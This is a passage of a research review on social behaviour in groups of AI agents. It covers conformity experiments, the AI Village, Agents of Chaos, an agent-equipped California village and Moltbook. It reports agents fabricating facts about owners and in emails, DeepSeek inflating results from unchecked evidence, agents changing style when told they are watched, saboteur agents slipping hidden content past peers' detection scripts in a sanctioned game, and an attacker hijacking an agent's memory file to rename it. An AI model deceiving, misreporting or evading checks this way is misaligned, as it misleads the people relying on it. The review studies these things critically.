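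Comparing what agents say with their actions or with records avoids some of these problems. Researchers did this with the credit ledger on Emergence World, and Chen did it with paid offers to leave a group. The promotion debate could be tested in a similar way if a secret ballot decided the outcome and the role description didn't give the agent an inclination. If an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro then argued for the candidate but voted against, its private answer would at least have counted toward the decision.

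An agent may also respond to an audience by saying nothing, which the two-channel debate did not allow. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, 2026) separates agents' private assessment of a discussion from their public remarks and lets agents differ in their willingness to speak. Agents that perceived pressure to stay silent were less willing to speak, while those that perceived a conflict with their own views were more willing.

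### When most of the group disagrees in private

If many members of a group falsify their preferences, each may wrongly conclude that the others are sincere. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to produce it in groups of 20 agents discussing policies such as a return to the office or a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 agents a private belief against the policy and 4 a private belief in favour. After two rounds of discussion, a scripted message expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, and two more rounds followed.

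YS tested eight models on 100 scenarios. The table shows how often opponents made neutral or supportive statements before the scripted message, and how often open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. In the middle column's runs, the prompt didn't describe the others as supportive or tell the agent to fit in.

| Model | Opponents who conformed, full prompt | Opponents who conformed, both cues removed | Scenarios where opposition then spread, full prompt |
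|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

The results in the middle column aren't enough to support YS's conclusion that conformity is emergent rather than a result of instructions. The prompt still labelled the agent's opinion "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF", which could encourage an agent to keep it private. It also still said who had endorsed the policy, and YS had designed those endorsements to discourage dissent. YS didn't test a single agent making a public statement without hearing from the others, so the results don't show how much the discussion contributed.

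The scoring is also crude, since it relies on keywords and counts neutral remarks as conformity. This probably did not exaggerate the effect much, because conformity was 70% when people rated 100 of the GPT-4o-mini discussions, compared with 58% under keyword scoring.

Agents who opposed the policy underestimated how many members of their group did too. When YS asked them privately, their average estimate was 66% on GPT-4o-mini, 49% on GPT-4o and 42% on Kimi-K2.7, while the true figure was 80%. Correcting this mistake did not help dissent spread on GPT-4o or Kimi-K2.7, which suggests that the mistake was not what kept them quiet. When the scripted message reported an anonymous poll showing 80% opposition, dissent spread in only 25% of scenarios on GPT-4o, fewer than with the original message, and in none on Kimi-K2.7. A vaguer message, that several people had privately shared the speaker's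 concerns, worked best on GPT-4o (64%) and Llama 3.3 70B (47%).

This test is imperfect because agents may have doubted a poll reported by one member. Still, it gives little support to the idea that they were holding back a view they would have expressed if they had known others agreed.

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied mistaken beliefs about a group in tasks with correct answers. Four agents first judged a case alone, for example whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer. They then judged it again after reading comments that hinted at a wrong answer without stating a vote. Across nine models, accuracy fell by 13 to 48 percentage points. Neutral comments had much less effect on most models, so the drop was rarely due to extra text alone.

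The experiment changed what agents knew about others, not who could see their answers, so it does not test self-presentation directly. It does offer evidence on whether misjudging a group leads agents to follow it. The agents' estimates of what their peers had privately decided were wrong 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B made the fewest of these errors but most often abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one (42% of answers), while Gemini 3.5 Flash made the most errors and did so in only 11%.

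Showing agents the others' actual private decisions restored accuracy to about its original level on most models and worked much better than the announced poll. But these decisions were often correct, so seeing them also helped agents solve the task. Sheshanarayana and colleagues therefore don't attribute the recovery solely to better beliefs about the group.

### Peers, bosses, crowds and researchers

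In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) varied the consequences of a vote. Their prompts described a meeting of 20 participants who had to choose whether to display an apple or a banana. Each model received a private preference for one fruit and heard from peers who preferred the other. The researchers repeated each condition 120 times, swapping the fruits' roles in some runs, and counted how often the model voted with its peers.

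Putting names on the ballot by itself increased conformity in four of the six models. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to names, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. It also conformed more when told that the same people would keep working together. Llama-3.1-70B conformed every time the ballot carried names, which left no room to measure a further increase. Llama-3.1-8B did not conform more in any condition, even when its peers had extra information about the room.

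Learning from others doesn't easily explain the effect of the named ballot, because there was no right choice of fruit and the peers' opinions stayed the same. The effect is good evidence of normative conformity in the behavioural sense, but it doesn't show that models want acceptance. Here too, the prompt supplied the private preference.

The rank of whoever backs a position seems to matter less than one might expect. YS compared five levels of authority, from a casual remark by a few peers to an order from the top. Average conformity was 88% at the lowest level and 80% at the next, and it did not rise steadily after that. But in the two-channel debate, a superior's power had a large effect on some models. One difference is that the superior there had affected the agent's own career or funding, or soon would. Models may respond more to consequences for the character they play than to rank.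 GPT-5.1's response to performance reviews fits this explanation, but no experiment has varied the two factors separately.

Larger crowds don't reliably produce more conformity either. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five and ten other participants. Group size often made no significant difference, and in many cases models chose the group's answer less often when the group was larger. Group size mattered less than how close the group's answer was to the model's own. YS likewise found no trend with GPT-4o-mini in groups of 10 to 40. The other participants in these experiments gave opinions as well as serving as an audience, so neither result shows how a larger silent audience would affect a model.

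Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, compared human and automated observers. Four agents on GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious. A notice in the prompt described one of five observation conditions, and each condition had 20 sessions. The main measure was the type–token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) and how much it changed between the first and last rounds.

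| What the notice said | Average change in vocabulary variety | Average message length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating | +24.9% | 1,205 |
| Monitoring and evaluation, no institution named | +24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring, no humans | +22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring, and the agents are isolated | +20.6% | 1,198 |
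| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring | +17.7% | 1,239 |

Vocabulary differed overall across the five conditions (F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = 0.031). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the conditions in the first and last rows differed significantly from each other, with averages about one standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 1.05). The simplest comparison, between researchers monitoring and nobody monitoring, was not significant (*d* of about 0.65).

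Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also argue that human observers affect agents more than automated observers do. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (*d* of about 0.36) and was not significant either, so this experiment doesn't confirm the claim, though a larger one might.

The result for message length is statistically much stronger (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < 0.001). Agents wrote longer messages for an audience that wasn't monitoring them than in any other condition. The difference from the monitored sessions is small in practice, about 34 characters, or 3%, but the standardised effect size (*d*) is about 1.9 because message length varied so little between sessions.

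The researchers report that a second set of sessions gave almost identical averages for the four conditions it included, with three of the four matching to the first decimal place. Sessions varied so much that two independent sets of 20 would normally differ by a percentage point or more, so the close match is puzzling and adds little confidence in the results.

The experiment suggests that observation affects style, at least for this model and topic. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found the same philosophical positions in every condition, but their examples from monitored sessions use more numbered lists and headings. This resembles impression management more than preference falsification. The topic may have strengthened the effect, because the monitored agents learned that researchers were assessing how they represented their own nature.

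### Reputation over many sessions

Agents can't build a reputation during a short debate, though they can be told about one. Bito and colleagues told models that a working relationship would continue, but that future was only a sentence in the prompt. The past favours in the two-channel debate were also text that the researchers had written. No agent dealt with a colleague who remembered what it had said a month earlier. RepuNet, the reputation system of Ren and colleagues, let agents keep records of how others probably saw them, but its tests measured cooperation and did not compare public with private answers. Longer-lasting audiences, such as the spectators of the AI Village and the voters on Moltbook, exist mainly outside controlled experiments.

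Over a longer period, memory could strongly affect whether an agent's public and private answers differ. In the two-channel debate, the history excluded private answers, so each new answer could build only on public statements. An agent that runs for months and stores only its public statements would be in a similar position. After enough sessions, its records might contain many endorsements of a position and no sign of its original doubts. Its private answers could then change to match its public ones. If the agent also stored its private notes, the difference might last much longer.

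Researchers could test this by running the promotion debate over 30 sessions with the same two agents. In a third of the runs, the junior agent would remember only its public statements, in another third only its private ones, and in the rest both. The senior agent would remember every public statement and could point out inconsistencies. In the final session, the researchers would remove the senior agent's power over the junior one. If the junior agent then returned to its original position only in runs where it remembered its private answers, its public agreement in the other runs would have lasted because of what the harness stored rather than because of continued pressure.

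## What happens when small groups of agents run for weeks among people?

Some groups of agents have already spent weeks or months among people who remember what the agents did. The AI Village has run in public since April 2025. In February 2026, a research project called Agents of Chaos put agents on Discord, a chat service, where their owners and other people could talk to them. That June, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each had a personal agent. All three are case studies rather than experiments, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of why it happens.

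| | AI Village | Agents of Chaos | California community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Since April 2025, on weekdays | 22 days | Four weeks |
| Agents | 4 at first, 27 in 2026 | 6, with memory records published for 3 | 239 |
| Memory | Notes that each agent writes and condenses | Files that each agent can edit, including its own instructions | A separate memory for each agent |
| Roles | Mostly unassigned | Assistant to an owner | Representative of one resident |
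| People | Staff set goals, and viewers could join the chat until August 2025 | Owners and researchers gave instructions and feedback | Residents sent messages and decided whom to meet |
| Records | Full logs on request, staff posts, machine-written summaries | A paper and a dashboard of file edits | The organisers' report and a public forum |

### The AI Village and its viewers

AI Digest, a British non-profit, runs the Village. Its staff give the agents a new goal most Mondays, such as raising money for charity. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the co-founder Adam Binksmith compares this to "creating an ecosystem that an anthropologist can go into and study".

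The population changed quickly at first. According to AI Digest's timeline, newer models had replaced three of the four original agents by 24 April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which arrived that day, was still there in November 2026.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) understates the human role in the Village by listing it as "setup-only". Binksmith reports that staff send one to four steering messages in a typical week and also decide whether agents may contact strangers. Gemini agents get extra reminders in their prompts about how to click and how many actions to request at once.

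Until August 2025, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Some viewers helped agents that were stuck, and others played tricks on them. During a contest to sell merchandise that began on 26 June 2025, agents fell for an elaborate hoax about surging "squirrel stocks". Claude Opus 4, which won with a profit of $126, played a fantasy villain for a while because a visitor suggested it.

Since staff closed the chat partway through, we can roughly separate the viewers' influence from the models' habits. If a pattern continued after August 2025, or appeared in an agent that arrived later, viewers' messages are unlikely to be the main cause.

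| Pattern | Before the chat closed | After it closed | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the squirrel hoax | Yes | Not reported | Viewers |
| Claude Opus 4 playing a villain | Yes | Not reported | A viewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro blaming its computer | Yes | Yes | The model and its memory notes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 supervising others | Not yet a member | Yes | The model, perhaps also its limited tools |
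| Claude agents using animal names | Not reported | Yes | One agent's text, which others took up |
| A week spent helping Gemini | No | Yes | The staff's instructions |

The animal names come from a bestiary of the Village that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in 2026, in which it described itself as an owl in a library. Other agents, especially those running on Claude, then began to call themselves by their animal names. This looks like a small convention, though nobody has tested whether Claude agents would have kept using the names without each other.

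The agents remained in contact with people after the chat closed. They still receive emails, though they often ignore them. In November 2026, Gemini's memory listed a human artist called Nervli among its main collaborators.

### A member who blamed the computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro often misclicks, and it has repeatedly blamed the results on computer faults or sabotage. It never managed to list a product in the 2025 merchandise contest. During a debate tournament that September, the agents stopped debating to document supposed bugs, 48% of which they could not reproduce.

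Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how the same agent behaved when it had some authority in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. During a project to reduce global poverty that began in October 2025, it appointed itself coordinator and sent messages such as "Your goal is countermanded". When Binksmith explained that most of the bugs were the agent's own mistakes, it recorded the correction as "The Great Misinterpretation" and dated it to day 252 of the Village (9 December).

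Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside observers of the Village, think this outlook spread. They saw Claude agents gradually accept Gemini's account and stop attempting tasks they could have done. At one point, the agents convinced themselves that staff had not spoken to them in two months. But all the agents struggled with the same interface, so some might have come to blame it without Gemini's influence. The observers did not count how often an agent changed its view after a message from Gemini.

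Gemini 3 Pro, which joined later, showed a similar suspicion. After Binksmith corrected its bug reports, the model wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, without mentioning him. The two models are related but have separate memories, so their similar behaviour suggests a habit from training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had been writing about hostile systems for months when Gemini 3 Pro arrived, so Gemini 3 Pro could also have picked up the idea from the chat.

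By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" and was trying to get round a network blockade that did not exist. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), staff made helping Gemini the goal for the whole Village on 22 June. Staff asked the other agents to stay true to what they thought was real, and let them control Gemini's computer remotely if Gemini wanted help.

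The agents did this in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the language of therapy, and GPT-5.1 was reluctant to leave its game. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the computer without asking. Claude Opus 4.8 then noticed that the agents were crowding Gemini and proposed waiting.

Several agents urged Gemini to test the connection before touching its firewall. A test download and a simulated software installation both worked, and Gemini formally withdrew its "hostile adversary" theory. The agents then got in each other's way by typing on the same computer at once, until Claude Opus 4.7 told all but one of them to stop.

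*Saving Gemini*, an account by AI Village's staff, reports that Gemini recovered in nine minutes, but the timestamps in the timeline's summary, which a Claude model wrote, suggest it took more than an hour. The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them, and it now blamed bugs instead of an enemy.

The help probably caused the change, because Gemini had been stuck for weeks and changed its mind the same day. But it got arguments, tests, practical assistance and a message from the staff all at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The episode also doesn't show that agents look after a struggling member unprompted, and neither does a week in autumn 2025 when staff asked the agents to give each other therapy.

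### Publishers, supervisors and followers

Gemini later found more lasting support. From July 2026 its goal was to write a web serial, and Claude Opus 4.8 became its publisher. Gemini pasted chapters into the chat, and Claude typeset them, changed duplicate titles and corrected inconsistencies in the story. In its memory, Gemini called Claude "my publisher". Gemini had also written more than 4,400 poems by 6 November, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile largely written by another Claude model.

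This division of work lasted for months and suited what each agent could do. It could be a social tie, but we would need to know whether Claude helped Gemini more than it would have helped any other agent with the same problems.

DeepSeek-V3.2 more often acted as a supervisor. It once demanded status updates every 30 seconds from an agent that was struggling with a game. By AI Digest's count, it directed other agents about one more time per hour than they directed it, the largest difference among the 16 agents listed. It also sent 16.8 chat messages an hour, compared with 9.4 for the next most talkative agent. DeepSeek cannot process images and sometimes needs others to operate graphical programs for it, which might explain some of its requests but probably not the demands for status updates.

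From July to November 2026, DeepSeek's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. It gave these relationships scores such as "84.25 points". Other agents warned against this, and DeepSeek apologised but continued, according to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*. It also reported seven technical comments in a campaign on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had appeared. DeepSeek then cut its own score from 98 to about 30.

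Despite such disputes, agents in the Village usually did what others asked. Gemini agreed to 96% of 450 requests and followed through on 88%. The others agreed to 97% of the 155 requests it made.

### Can the agents fool each other?

In early 2026, the staff set up a game to test whether agents could deceive one another. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how 12 agents had to build a role-playing game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. A saboteur had to put a recognisable reference to an egg into the role-playing game without the others noticing. The group could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out suspects.

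Two saboteurs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got an egg reference past the group, each on its second attempt. The other agents had written programs that searched new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 drew an egg instead. The group caught Claude Haiku 4.5, which announced its plan in the group chat, as well as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had at first refused to play the saboteur, partly because the others might vote it out and stop it working on the game.

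The group was also bad at judging evidence. GPT-5 was quiet on the first day because of technical problems, and the others grew suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the spacing of GPT-5's code. Every other agent agreed with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur.

Another time, the agents abandoned a correct accusation. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was the saboteur, then denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs, but Sonnet still denied it, and other agents began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

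So agents can fool each other, at least when someone tells them to. The game doesn't show how often they would try it on their own, and it isn't a fair ranking of the models' skill, because the die gave them unequal chances. An agent has a 40% chance of never rolling a 1 in a five-day week, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 never rolled one.

Viewers can't have prompted the suspicion through the chat, which had closed months before. The rules gave every agent a reason to suspect the others, but no rule required DeepSeek to find a pattern in blank spaces. DeepSeek may have a habit of reporting evidence it has not checked. In November 2026, it counted 1,059 "violations" in an audit, then admitted it had used the wrong method.

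### When Ash became Amber

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), each agent had a human owner. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, memory files and scheduled tasks. They could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The agents were on two Discord servers, where researchers gave them tasks and feedback, and where some could also talk to each other.

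The project's dashboard, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026), follows Ash, Doug and Mira, three of the six agents. In 22 days they made 707 edits to text files, 71 of them to their main memory files. Many of the others were to research essays, daily logs and task lists. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook. Doug and Mira wrote a long essay together on how autonomous agents think, and Doug designed a way for agents to communicate, which it called "The Callosum". According to the dashboard, no researcher had asked for any of these. The choice of subject is not very surprising, though, since the agents worked among people who were studying agents.

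The memory files also held the agents' identities, so an agent learned that it was Ash rather than Doug by reading them. On 11 February, an attacker gained control of what Ash wrote there. Ash rewrote its main memory file in full twice within ten minutes, and its name in the file became "Amber". The attacker still controlled the later version, although it might look like a recovery.

Ash got its old name back in a separate session. The dashboard records no full rewrite of the memory file during that session, so it is unclear what restored the name. It could have come from another file, a smaller edit or the conversation itself.

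The episode shows that an agent can lose its name while its underlying model stays the same. Its values and manner may or may not have changed too. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask Ash and Amber the same questions and compare their answers.

In another case that Kozobarich describes, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to deceive them. But both relied on the same sign of identity, which might have been compromised, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. An agent that can't trust its own files might well ask another agent to confirm its identity, but that only helps if the other agent has a separate source of information.

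### A village of 239 personal agents

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long temporary village in northern California, where people live together and attend talks, meals and workshops. In June 2026, its organisers offered participants personal agents, and they describe the results in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. Each agent had its own memory and exchanged messages with its owner on Telegram. At first, people mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was. The organisers recorded 4,866 messages to the agents, or about 20 per agent over four weeks.

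The agents also looked for people their owners might want to meet.

1. Residents told their agents what they were looking for, such as a collaborator, advice on moving or a home for a large dog. The system recorded 505 of these wishes.
2. A service called Index Network compared wishes and profiles, and found 9,688 possible connections.
3. The agents negotiated with each other over whether an introduction made sense. They could ask questions, demand evidence or refuse.
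4. The system suggested 572 introductions to residents.
5. In 147 cases, both people accepted and began chatting.

About 6% of the possible connections therefore led to a suggestion, and residents accepted about a quarter of the suggestions. The 9,688 figure mostly reflects how loosely the service defined a possible connection. There are 28,441 ways to pair 239 people, so the possible connections would cover a third of all pairs if each involved a different pair. About 82% of the negotiations ended within two exchanges, and those that led to an accepted introduction took a median of 4.9 seconds. The median time between discovery and both people saying yes was 20 hours.

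Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news report, says in its summary that the agents led to 147 face-to-face meetings, but the organisers' figure counts only people who started chatting. Some did meet, including one who opened with "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you" (Hermes was the software behind the agents). The organisers don't report how many contacts became friendships or working relationships.

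A resident also built the agents a public forum, where they introduced themselves, wrote 469 posts and worked on a charter they called a living constitution. Huxiu describes the charter as spontaneous, but the organisers' account doesn't establish who first proposed it or how much the owners contributed.

It was not always clear who was speaking on the forum. On 13 June, two apparently separate agents, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, joined the same discussion from a single account. On 18 June, an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions for sale. Others objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a product, and they argued for several rounds. The objectors may have been defending a shared norm, or each may have been following its owner's wishes.

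Some agents made things up about their owners. One early tester praised the set-up but added, "It hallucinated an interesting summary about me though." Other agents credited their owners with ideas the owners had never had. The organisers don't say how often this happened. Such errors could do more harm here than in a private chat, because other agents used the profiles to decide whom to introduce.

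The same problem could affect decisions about money. Residents created 82 political personas, called Sims, which judged proposals for a community fund. The Sims' judgements determined how to spend $10,000, without the owners confirming the result. One owner said their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote.

### What recurred, and what a comparison would need

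In all three settings, agents wrote a great deal about themselves and about how agents should work together. The Village's agents wrote guides for newcomers, Doug designed his communication method, and the California agents worked on their charter. The software and owners differed, so this behaviour probably comes partly from what language models generally do when they have time and a place to write. Agents can produce such texts without having a culture, and Kozobarich found that agents in the Village rarely returned to what they had written.

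Agents also invented facts about people in at least two of the settings. Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks, and AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most contained errors or inventions. In one campaign, the agents eventually turned a polite refusal from the charity Heifer International into a claim that its teams were using the agents' software. The California agents invented facts about their own owners, so representing an owner doesn't prevent the problem.

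Helpful agents got in each other's way, too. Too many tried to type on Gemini's computer, and in California they used up the credits they shared. Residents there also had more promising conversations than they could fit in.

Other patterns seem to belong to particular models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in a hostile computer was not typical of the Village, or even of every Gemini model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the agents that told it that it was deluded. DeepSeek's scoring of relationships was also unusual. But the Village usually has only one agent per model, so a model's habit looks the same as one that came from a single agent's memory. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, who works on the Village, says that models arrive with their own tendencies, but that an agent can also develop a persona by choosing what to remember.

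Village staff ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent with different software from the first and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. However, the original directed others more often than they directed it, by 0.3 requests an hour, while the second agent was directed more often than it directed others, by 0.2. If these counts are reliable, the same model can lead in one case and follow in another. The cause could be the software, the agents' histories or chance, and one pair is too few to tell which.

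Long case studies are still valuable, because a short experiment would probably have missed Gemini's relapses or its months with a publisher. The full logs also let researchers trace a false belief from one message to the next. But the published incidents are the ones observers found interesting, and some of the summaries come from models that might favour their own model family, such as the account by a Claude model in which Claude patiently corrects Gemini's work.

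Each deployment would need a different comparison. The one for the Village would run several agents on the same model, some in a group and some alone, to see which come to distrust their computers. The one for Agents of Chaos would use copies of Ash with the same history but different names in their memory files.

The California results lack a comparison with a similar village without personal agents, and people who live together for a month meet anyway. Mielke's *What Happens When You Give a Community Its Own Brain?* describes a much simpler system that had already produced introductions at an earlier Edge Esmeralda, a single chatbot called Eddie shared by more than 600 people. Three of them separately told the same woman that Eddie had said they should meet her. The organisers now want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the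 two. If the activities led by people included introductions, they would give some idea of how many of the 147 introductions would have happened without the agents.

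## Did the agents on Moltbook become a society?

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while people can only watch. Each agent has a human owner, who sets it up and claims it with a post on X. Within days, observers reported that agents had apparently created a religion, manifestos and a token economy. Researchers who studied those first weeks mostly found that agents wrote as though they lived in a society but had little lasting effect on each other. They disagree about how agents responded to votes and how much of the writing came from people.

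Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and the site is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, but only about 207,000 with a verified owner. The registered total is a poor guide to participation. In early February, when the site claimed 1.5 million agents, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned all of them.

### How an agent joins and wakes up

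Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, the software behind Ash and Doug in the Agents of Chaos project. A file called SOUL.md describes an agent's personality, including its tone, interests and limits. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then starts taking part.

1. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file that explains how to use the site.
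2. The file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at intervals.
3. On waking, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed, perhaps comments and perhaps posts.
4. It then does nothing more on the site until the timer wakes it again.

At first, agents checked the site about every four hours. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes. The company can therefore change what many agents do by editing one file.

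The studies disagree about whether the agents remembered each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had no persistent memory between sessions, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory among the platform's features. OpenClaw provides memory files, so whether an agent remembered others probably depended on what it saved.

### Communities, tokens and a lobster religion

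*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 56 communities, called submolts, at the start of the surge on 30 January and 10,854 by the end of that day. Agents created 6,985 of them in one hour.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that the agents became a society. They followed 27,269 agents for nine days and searched their posts and comments for social themes. Governance and the economy each came up almost 100,000 times. Agents mostly introduced themselves in the first two days and then turned to institutions and trade. Fifty submolts had a religious theme. The best-known religion was Crustafarianism, a parody with five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a promise that memory would survive in backups of SOUL.md.

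Keyword counts show what agents wrote about, which is weaker evidence of a society than what they did. Crustafarianism's submolt had 51 subscribers and 153 posts. Almost half of all submolts (47.3%) became inactive within an hour of being created. Some of the economic activity was repetition, with one operation posting the same token-creation command 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

Complaints about such posts are better evidence of shared rules. On 9 February, agents posted 356,389 commands for a token system called mbc-20, 96% of that day's posts. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 886 posts discussing mbc-20 in submolts unrelated to tokens. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Of the 60 submolts that discussed the commands but received none, half had at least one complaint.

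This comes close to a norm in the narrower sense, because agents objected to other agents' conduct. But Feng and colleagues did not test whether the objections changed any agent's behaviour, and a script that posts a fixed command will not read the replies. They also report that 130 of 189 larger submolts had a recognisable style of post, but one script or one model's usual style could account for that.

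### Comments without conversations

Moltbook had very few of the two-way exchanges that lasting relationships need. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of 148,273 interacting pairs had replied to each other. Nearly nine in ten comments responded directly to a post, and fewer than one in a thousand belonged to a deeper exchange of replies. The quarter of agents that wrote most about consciousness and autonomy had 38% fewer partners than the next quarter.

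Reciprocity was also low in later counts, at 2.9% in Feng and colleagues' data and 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, both far below the share of mutual follows on Chirper.

Spam explains some of the low reciprocity. Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments up to 5 February, nearly all of them on one day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Few agents had reason to answer such comments, and every unanswered contact lowers the reciprocity rate.

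The checklist probably mattered more, because until about 1 March it included no step for checking replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. An agent can't answer a reply it never sees, so the low figures show that relationships were rare, not that these agents were incapable of them.

### Did agents follow the votes?

Li, Li and Zhou tested for socialization, which they define as change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond ordinary drift. Their data cover 290,251 posts up to 8 February. In one test, they checked whether agents moved towards the kind of post that had earned them votes.

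The test takes ten consecutive posts by an agent and picks the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. It then compares the average embedding of the agent's next ten posts with the average embedding of each set. The distance between two averages is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

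Suppose an agent called Odile writes five posts about ships and five about recipes. Her three most popular posts are about ships, and her three least popular are about recipes. For simplicity, every ship post has the embedding (1, 0) and every recipe post has (0, 1). Of her next ten posts, eight are about ships.

| | Distance from popular posts | Distance from unpopular posts |
|---|---|---|
| First ten posts | 0.29 | 0.29 |
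| Next ten posts | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Change | −0.26 | +0.47 |

Odile's net progress is 0.47 − (−0.26) = 0.73, so she has moved in the direction of the votes. But she might have turned to ships for some other reason, so the researchers shuffled the scores among each agent's first ten posts and recalculated net progress.

One shuffle of Odile's scores might put two ship posts and a recipe in the top three, and two recipes and a ship post in the bottom three. Her net progress would then be 0.33, and the opposite shuffle would give −0.33. Shuffled results average zero, and their spread shows how large a value can arise by chance. If many agents followed votes, the real values would mostly be higher than the shuffled ones.

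They did not. The true values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones, both for meaning and for word patterns.

Two other tests gave the same result. Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post, typically 20 of each. The later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on, judged against random posts from the same day. They also split each agent's history in half and found that agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it.

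The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential members or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The site had no widely known figures, or at least none that agents could name when asked.

These tests rule out a strong general pull, but the voting test could miss real adaptation. In the larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, and when most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the choice of "popular" and "unpopular" posts is partly arbitrary. The test also included only agents with at least 20 posts, while the average author had written seven or eight. As with replies, agents may never have looked at their scores, so Li and colleagues may be wrong to describe them as ignoring feedback.

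### What MoltNet measured

Feng and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". They merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February. For each agent, they treated the post with the most upvotes as a reward and compared what the agent did before and after that post.

The first measure is the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. It averaged about 60% for agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking.

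A share above 50% does not by itself show encouragement, because an agent can reach it without changing its behaviour. If an agent posts once a day for 30 days and its best post comes on day 10, it writes 20 of its 30 posts afterwards, or 67%. The share also tends to be lower for agents with few posts. When the best post is equally likely to be any of *n* posts, the average share that follows it is (*n* − 1) / 2*n*, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49% for one with fifty. Some of the difference between high-karma and low-karma agents could therefore come from how much they posted.

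The second measure compares an agent's posts with its profile description. Across 9,214 agents, average similarity fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, with declines for 71% of agents. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that rewards lead agents to depart from their stated personas.

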